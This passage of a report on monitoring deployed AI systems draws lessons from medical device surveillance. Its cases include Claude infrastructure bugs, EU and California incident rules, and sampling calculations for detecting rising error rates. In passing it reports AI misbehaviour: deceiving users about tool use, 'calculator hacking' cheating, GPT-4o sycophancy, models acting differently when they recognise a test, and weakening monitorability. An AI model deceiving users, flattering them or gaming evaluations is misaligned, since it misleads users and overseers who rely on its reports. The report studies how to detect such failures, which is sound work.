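| A bug in the compiler, the program that translates the model's code for the chips | Late August to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out of consideration |

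In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a problem related to the compiler bug. They removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had been hiding. This bug also appeared and disappeared with unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

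Anthropic's evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer to a test question may still be right. Another reason was probably the small share of requests affected. The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic changed how it spread requests across its servers, and the share then rose to 16% in the worst hour.

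Suppose the model normally gets 90% of test questions right, but only 70% of those sent to the wrong server. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall score falls from 90% to 89.84%. Detecting this reliably would take about 218,000 questions, by the formula used earlier for a fall in sensitivity. With 16% misrouted, the score falls to 86.8%, and about 590 questions would be enough. The questions would have to go through the same routing as customers' requests, because a test on a separate, correctly configured server would miss the fault. Anthropic has said it will now run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

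An average also hides the fact that the fault affected some users more than others. After one request went to the wrong server, the same user's next request was likely to go there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted, and some of them were probably affected much more than the average suggests. Similarly, pooled results from ten hospitals can hide a failure at one of them.

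User reports both helped and confused the investigation. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to a routine server change made that day. The three faults produced different symptoms in different places, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. As Willison notes, such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, so a company has some reason to doubt them. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. Engineers therefore depended on users for examples, and in its incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for "detailed community reports that helped us identify and isolate these bugs".

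The reports could not show how many people the faults had affected. Anthropic worked that out from its own records, since a provider that runs the system can count every request. With medical devices, by contrast, nobody may know how often a product is used. However, the 16% is the share of requests that went to the wrong server, not the share that got a bad answer.

Some engineers doubted Anthropic's remedy. In a comment quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Mike Hearn remarked on an apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks of single pieces of code) and a plan to rely on more evaluations instead. His criticism is partly fair, because a simple check can find Thai characters in an English answer with far less effort than a benchmark can, and Anthropic did add one. However, a unit test might not have caught an intermittent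 compiler bug.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic had a similar problem seven months later, this time in the product built around its models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes made in March and April 2026. The model weights did not cause the problem, and companies that used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface saw no decline.

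On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort had produced slightly less capable answers but much shorter waits. Users said the tool felt less intelligent, and most of them never changed the default back themselves. Anthropic had misjudged which side of this trade-off users would prefer, and it restored the old setting on 7 April.

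The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Anthropic wanted to delete the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the program deleted it again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

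The third was a line in the system prompt that limited the text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After the release on 16 April, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines of the prompt one at a time, and one evaluation showed a drop of 3%. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. The line was released on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so people who switched to that model had no earlier experience of it for comparison. Only people who stayed with Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, which the line also affected, could have noticed a familiar model getting worse.

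As in 2025, the evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems users described. Anthropic credits the people who used its feedback command or posted examples that engineers could repeat. It has promised to have more staff use the same version as the public, release risky changes gradually, and test every change to the system prompt more broadly. If the company randomly chooses who gets a change first, a gradual release also lets it compare users with and without the change over the same days.

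These accounts are unusually detailed, but they come from the companies responsible, and outsiders cannot check the figures. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it does not usually share so much about its infrastructure. The published cases therefore do not show how often such failures happen.

### What providers have to report

Laws on AI incidents now exist in Europe and California, but most of the channels collect single cases:

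| Channel | Start | What it collects | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | With the high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Performance over the system's life, held by the provider | Possible, depending on the monitoring plan |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | With the high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Single serious incidents | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025 | Single serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | None |
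| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Single critical safety incidents | None |
| Public incident databases | Already running | Single cases, many of them from the news | None |

Articles 72 and 73 apply to high-risk AI systems, meaning those that form part of certain regulated products or serve listed purposes such as hiring. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Article 73 requires the provider to promptly notify national authorities of serious incidents (Latham & Watkins, 2025), which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights.

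The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for incident reporting. An amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force six days before that date and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, but Articles 72 and 73 probably have little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply.

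Article 72 is the only one of these duties aimed at aggregate performance. Its usefulness will depend largely on the monitoring plan each provider must write, for which the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template. The template would supply a denominator for calculating error rates if it required the number of uses, outputs checked and outputs found wrong, rather than only a description of procedures. The plan is part of the system's technical documentation, which providers prepare for regulators, not the public.

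An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk unless its provider intends it for one of the listed purposes, so neither article would clearly have covered the GPT-4o or Claude failures. If a high-risk system runs on its provider's own general-purpose model, incident reports will generally go to the Commission's AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority.

Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, have had a separate duty since 2 August 2025. Article 55 requires them to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, 2025). A provider might have to report a sycophantic answer that contributed to someone's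 death. It would be unlikely to report that a model had become slightly more flattering to everyone, for the same reason that case reports miss a medical device's falling sensitivity.

California's SB 53 covers rarer and more extreme events. Developers of the largest models must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, such as an injury or death caused by loss of control over a model, within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. From 2027, the Office must produce an anonymized summary of incidents each year. The law does not require data on how often people used the models, so a yearly total gives a count of incidents but not a rate.

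Rao and colleagues list three public databases of AI incidents: the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. Each has its own criteria for what counts as an incident, so their totals are not comparable. A participant in one of the workshops behind the report complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. A rise in entries could therefore reflect more failures, more use or more interest from journalists. The Commission wants its own incident reporting to match the OECD's framework, according to A&O Shearman, which might lead to common definitions.

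### Official work on monitoring in 2026

Rao and colleagues wrote their report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it in March 2026. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and by staff from more than ten federal agencies. It imposes no duties and collects no performance data. The report divides monitoring into six kinds, covering a system's functions, infrastructure, interaction with people, security, compliance with rules and large-scale effects on society.

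The participants' main complaint was the lack of trusted standards. One said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". They also asked how a company could review its logs without invading users' privacy, a problem that slowed Anthropic's engineers in 2025. Infrastructure monitoring came up relatively rarely in both the papers and the workshops, although all three of the 2025 Claude faults arose in infrastructure. Interaction with people, a category that includes sycophancy, took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the literature. Rao and colleagues say this may be a sign that researchers have neglected it.

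The report also says that a developer may not know what its customers do with a model, and that customers cannot see how the developer runs it. The FDA's paper on generative AI devices raises the same problem for device makers that rely on another company's model. In the 2025 routing fault, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18% for customers using Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% for those using Google's. Two businesses that bought the same model that August could therefore have had quite different results without any way to see why.

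## A monitoring plan for a general AI system

The history of AI medical devices suggests eight ways the provider of a chatbot or agent can find failures in its own product. Each would have helped to prevent, reveal or explain a problem described earlier.

| Step | Medical problem behind it |
|---|---|
| State the intended uses, and what counts as failure in each | People having a heart attack trusted a "normal" result from a monitor that only detects irregular rhythms |
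| Record the version and configuration behind every output | Adverse event reports have no separate field for the software version |
| Rerun a fixed test set after every change | New versions of Emano Flow recorded sound at the wrong rate for two months |
| Have experts grade a random sample of real use | Nobody reports the additional missed cases when a device's sensitivity falls |
| Count results by use and user group, with a denominator | Reports about TruDi rose about eightfold, but nobody knows how many operations used it |
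| Before release, set alarm limits and name a person who can roll back | Michigan paused its sepsis alerts only after nurses complained |
| Let outsiders audit | Epic reported an AUC of at least 0.76 for its sepsis model, and independent auditors found 0.63 |
| Publish the results | Makers of authorized sepsis software must monitor it but need not publish what they find |

### Defining failure and recording the configuration

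A provider can't list every use of a chatbot, but it can start with the most common uses and those where an error does the most harm. For each use, graders need a written description of failure specific enough for two of them to agree. For health questions, a failure might be telling someone with stroke symptoms to wait until morning. For a coding agent, it might be deleting files the user wanted to keep.

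If the provider later changes a description, it should regrade some old conversations under the new one. Otherwise, a stricter description will make the model look worse even if its behavior hasn't changed. Three reasonable definitions of sepsis gave AUCs from 0.85 to 0.94 for the same scores, and judging a conversation leaves even more room for interpretation.

The record of each output should identify the model, the system prompt, the settings, the tools, any memory used and the type of server. A short code that points to a stored description of the configuration is enough. Collecting this information is difficult because the parts of a large system run on many machines that keep separate logs, a problem that participants raised in the workshops described by Rao and colleagues.

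Without such a record, a provider cannot distinguish drift from the effects of its own changes. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, such as deceiving users about the use of tools. The rates often varied more during the life of one model than they changed when a new model replaced it. Drift in what people ask could explain this, but OpenAI, where the researchers work, also updated the system prompt during those periods, so the researchers could not tell how much of the variation came from users.

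### Testing every change

The fixed test set should go through the same servers, prompts and tools as customers' requests, as the Claude faults showed. Nubank, a bank that uses AI agents for customer service, runs simulated conversations before each change reaches customers. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a batch of 100 takes less than ten minutes. The tests caught agents that called tools incorrectly and a server configuration that lacked the component for reading tool calls. Nubank tests with imitations of any tools that could change a customer's account, so the tests do not show what happens when the agent uses the real ones.

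A fixed set also becomes outdated as people find new uses for a system. Williams and colleagues therefore replay recent conversations:

1. Take a random sample of conversations with the current model, after removing information that identifies users.
2. Keep each conversation up to one of the user's messages and delete the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next answer.
4. Look for new kinds of misbehaviour, and use an automated grader to estimate how common each kind is.
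5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations and compare the rates with the forecast.

The researchers tested this method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the categories of prohibited content that OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts also covers, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual test.

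The method is much less reliable for predicting the rates themselves. Its forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five, and for GPT-5.4 they were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. It predicted that one form of cheating, "calculator hacking", would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation did not fully reproduce the real system, including its tools. Without those differences, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. At least between these releases, the quality of the simulation therefore mattered more than changes in what users asked.

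Replaying conversations is a good way to catch large faults before release, but it can't replace monitoring afterwards. Its forecasts of error rates are often wrong by a factor of two, so they can't show whether a harmful error is about to become twice as common.

### Grading a random sample of real use

Providers already receive ratings and complaints, but only from users who choose to send them. One participant in the workshops expected that users would ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy users would answer. Ratings can also be too favourable. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a user might come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement or act against their own values. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval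 than average. A provider that relied on ratings would therefore judge these conversations to be better than average.

These risks also became more common in the rated conversations over time, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to any model, partly because the kind of people who give feedback may have changed. A random sample of all conversations each month would have avoided that problem, but it still would not have shown whether the model or its users had changed.

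The provider has to break down the results to find the cause. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three main kinds of information for this work: data on how companies build a model into their products, on how people use those products, and on incidents and effects. Different companies, such as a bank and the provider of the model behind its chatbot, often hold different parts of this information.

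The two companies can divide the monitoring. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers track drift and the system's stability, while organizations that adopt it check its effects on clinical work or users. The companies would still have to share their counts. If the bank records 40 harmful answers and only the provider knows how many answers the chatbot gave, neither can calculate the rate of harmful answers.

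### Alarms, audits and publication

Monitoring is of little use if nobody has decided what to do when it finds a problem. The FDA has contracted ECRI (2026), a health care safety nonprofit, to monitor AI devices in real use. ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, advises hospitals to settle who has authority over a device before they start using it. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) breaks this into three decisions: who can override a single result, who can suspend the device across a unit, and who can declare it safe to use again.

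An AI provider needs to make the same decisions. The person who can roll back an update should preferably not be the one responsible for releasing it on time. The provider should also write down the alarm limit before release, because a bad result is easier to explain away once the new version is popular.

Schabacker also doubts that human review is worth much if nobody checks the reviewers. Even a clinician's glance at an X-ray can count as a review. A provider can test its graders by adding conversations with known errors to the ones they review and counting how many of the errors they find.

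Outside auditors could regrade a random sample of the provider's conversations under a confidentiality agreement. They can also replay public conversations on any company's model without the provider's help. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found these forecasts weaker but still informative. However, people who agreed to make their chats public may ask different things from other users.

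Finally, the provider should publish the number of conversations, the number graded, the number of failures, the definition of failure and the versions covered. Companies have reason not to, because a provider that looks carefully for errors will report more of them than a rival that doesn't look, just as a careful device maker may file more adverse event reports. Rules requiring every large provider to use the same sampling method would remove much of this disadvantage.

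### An example with ten million conversations a day

Suppose a provider's system has ten million conversations a day and makes a harmful error in 1 of every 10,000. If an update doubles that rate, the number of harmful conversations rises from 1,000 to 2,000 a day.

The formula used earlier for a fall in sensitivity gives about 80,000 as the number of random conversations experts would have to grade to detect the change. This is slightly too few, because the formula is inexact for such rare events. With 100,000 conversations, the provider would expect 10 errors at the old rate and 20 at the new one. If 16 or more errors trigger the alarm, the chance of a false alarm is 5% and the chance of detecting the doubling is 84%. At three minutes per conversation, the grading would take 5,000 hours.

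An automated grader is much cheaper, but its false positives can swamp the result. Suppose it flags 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If it screens 111,000 random conversations, the expected results are:

| | Error rate 1 in 10,000 | Error rate 2 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 11 | 22 |
| Harmful and flagged | 10 | 20 |
| Harmless and flagged | 1,110 | 1,110 |
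| All flags | 1,120 | 1,130 |
| Apparent error rate | 101 in 10,000 | 102 in 10,000 |

At first, the apparent rate is about 100 times the true rate. The doubling adds only 10 flags, while chance alone makes the total vary by about 33.

Screening all ten million conversations would reduce the role of chance, and the provider could try to subtract the expected false positives:

true rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

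But this works only if the provider knows the false positive rate almost exactly. If that rate rose from 1% to 1.01%, perhaps because users had started to discuss a new subject, the formula would give an error rate of 2.1 in 10,000 even though the true error rate had not changed. To measure the false positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points, experts would have to check about 3.8 million harmless conversations.

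Two-stage sampling solves most of this problem by cutting the experts' work from 5,000 hours to 56. The automated grader screens 111,000 random conversations, and experts read only the 1,120 or so that it flags. They should again find about 10 harmful conversations at the old rate and 20 at the new one, so the same alarm limit works. If the grader starts to flag more harmless conversations, the experts have more to read, but the number of confirmed errors stays the same.

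The experts also make mistakes. If they judge 1% of the harmless flagged conversations to be harmful, they add 11 false errors to the 10 real ones and set off the alarm. A second expert should therefore recheck every conversation that the first judges harmful. This adds about 20 readings, but both experts may still misjudge a borderline case.

A more serious weakness is that the experts never see what the automated grader misses. If the update also makes the errors harder to recognize and the grader's sensitivity falls from 90% to 45%, the grader will flag 10 of the 22 harmful conversations. The experts will then find the same number as before and won't notice the doubling.

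Experts should therefore read some unflagged conversations too. If they read 1,000 and find none that are harmful, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of unflagged conversations are harmful. For this provider, that could still be almost 30,000 a day. Such a sample could reveal a common fault that nobody thought to look for, as sycophancy in GPT-4o probably was, but not a rare one. The provider can also regularly test the grader on conversations known to be harmful, including some written by the newest model.

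If the provider repeats the two-stage test every day, a 5% chance of a false alarm means about one false alarm every 20 days. Raising the limit from 16 to 20 confirmed errors reduces this to about one in 290 days. The test then has a 53% chance of detecting the doubling each day, so detection takes about two days on average. A control chart that combines the results of several days could do better.

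Large providers can collect data faster than small hospitals, which may wait almost two years for enough confirmed cases. A use that makes up 1% of this provider's conversations still produces 100,000 a day, nearly enough for a separate test. Expert grading limits how many uses the provider can track, because ten uses take ten times as much grading as one.

Regulators have begun to examine automated grading for medicine. The FDA is paying Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to develop a "jury" of language models that judges AI-written radiology reports (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). The project covers one million examinations. Several models may produce fewer false positives than one, but only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

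### Where the analogy with medicine fails

A sepsis predictor has one use, but a chatbot has many, so its overall error rate is an average over tasks as different as writing cover letters, writing computer code and answering questions about chest pain. Suppose all the harmful errors in the example occur in health conversations, affecting 20 in every 10,000 of them. If health conversations grow from 5% to 10% of all conversations, the overall rate doubles even though the model is as accurate as before. The alarm would sound, but returning to the previous model would not help. The provider would have to recognize that the mix of uses had changed and make health answers safer.

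Many uses also have no reference label. Specialists usually agree on whether a stored head scan shows a haemorrhage, but there may be no correct answer to whether someone should leave a partner, and the consequences of that decision may appear years later, where the provider can't observe them. Rao and colleagues count the lack of reliable correct answers among the main barriers to monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* calls for statistical tests that need fewer labels, which would help where labels are expensive but not where experts disagree about the correct label.

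Privacy limits what a provider can examine. Sharma and colleagues used Clio, a tool that uses a model to analyse and group conversations, so that researchers read summaries of many conversations instead of the originals. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Even a somewhat lower rate could mean thousands of such conversations a day for the provider in the example. Because the researchers could see only single conversations, they mostly measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm. Clio also cannot establish what a user intended.

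Williams and colleagues excluded business customers and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also excluded temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Their rates may not apply to any of these groups. A provider could ask business customers to run the same two-stage test on their own conversations and return only the counts.

Users also adapt to a chatbot more freely than a hospital adapts to a scanner. Some may stop asking questions it answers badly, which lowers the measured error rate even though the model hasn't improved. Others may trust it enough to stop checking its answers, so the same error does more harm. Some users rephrase a forbidden request until the system answers it, whereas patients don't normally try to make a mammography AI fail.

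A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, which a locked mammography AI cannot do. In Williams and colleagues' study, models suspected a test about as often in replayed conversations as in real ones, and much less often than in traditional evaluations, which is a strong reason to build tests from real use. Monitors of AI agents commonly review the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make such monitoring work are weakening.

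For agents, even the denominator of an error rate is uncertain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that an agent's surroundings can change during a session and that its actions have real consequences. One task may involve hundreds of actions. If each task takes 100 actions, an agent that makes a harmful error in 1 of every 10,000 actions could make one in about 1 of every 100 tasks. Audits of sepsis models gave very different results when they counted hours instead of hospital stays, and a provider could similarly make an agent look safer by reporting errors per action instead of per task.

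### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

Many people want AI to be regulated more like medicine, but their proposals differ. Some want approval before release. In October 2026 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that AI companies should have to convince a regulator that their products are safe, as drug companies must, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a scheme for approving the most advanced models and recommends how governments should prepare for it. The newest proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* (4 December 2026), would require independent safety tests before use or deployment and ban the most dangerous systems.

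Supporters of approval, including the AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that a regulator has the most power before a product is sold and that it is hard to make companies comply afterward. The institute's later report, *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), criticizes AI regulation for relying almost entirely on holding companies responsible after harm occurs, often because journalists or underfunded regulators discovered it.

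Hinton compares AI with drugs, but most AI medical devices reach the market through 510(k). Under a similar process, a chatbot developer might only have to show that a new model was substantially equivalent to the last one. The faulty GPT-4o update could well have passed, because approval can stop only the failures that someone has thought to test for, and none of OpenAI's tests measured sycophancy.

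Other proposals follow the FDA's model of post-market monitoring. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that developers and users report adverse events to a government system, as doctors do for drugs and vaccines, and calls this a "critical first step". Such reports would be useful for failures that one person can recognize, but without a count of all uses they would have the same limitations as MAUDE. *Beyond Training* (2026) favours drug monitoring as a model because drug monitoring has to pick out a few severe events from many minor ones. It also compares AI oversight with financial and aviation monitoring, and concludes that "none maps one-to-one".

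One reasonable objection to this plan is that it copies a system that works poorly in medicine. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the FDA's post-market monitoring as structurally weaker than its premarket review and dependent on manufacturers' own reports. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, writes that the UK, the EU and the US all moved more oversight of medical AI into real-world use during 2026, which will help only if someone enforces and pays for the monitoring. These criticisms are a good reason not to rely on incident reports, but they count less against random sampling and independent audits. Regulators have rarely required these two methods, though they produced much of the best evidence about medical AI.

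*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that approval costs lives by delaying useful products. Its main example is beta blockers, heart drugs that the FDA approved years after European regulators did. It also notes that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while an AI model may be replaced within 10 to 15 months. This is a strong objection to requiring drug-style trials for every model, especially since updates can arrive several times a month, but a weak objection to monitoring, which lets the provider release the product first.

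The essay also argues that paperwork favours large companies, and this does apply to monitoring. The sample a provider needs depends on the error rate, not the number of users. A company with 10,000 conversations a day would need the same 111,000 conversations and 56 hours of expert work as the provider in the example, and collecting the conversations would take 11 days. Its grading would cost about 90 times as much per conversation handled as the large provider's daily test. Regulators could exempt small companies from some duties or let those that use the same model pool their results, which would have the same drawback as for hospitals.

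Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, expects an FDA-style agency to favour established companies and punish political opponents. He still prefers it to the current American arrangement, arguing that a process set up by Congress would at least provide public reasons and a right of appeal. The government provided neither when it used export controls against Anthropic's models in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses a body like FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Such a body might hire experts more easily, but it would depend on the companies it was supposed to check.

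None of these arrangements lets a developer recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. Medtronic knew that its 2021 recall covered 21,685 heart monitors, whereas the developer of an open-weight model may not know who has a copy, how they have changed it or what they use it for. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. A company that hosts the model for customers can still follow the eight steps for its own service. For copies that people run privately, the developer has to find serious faults before publishing the weights.
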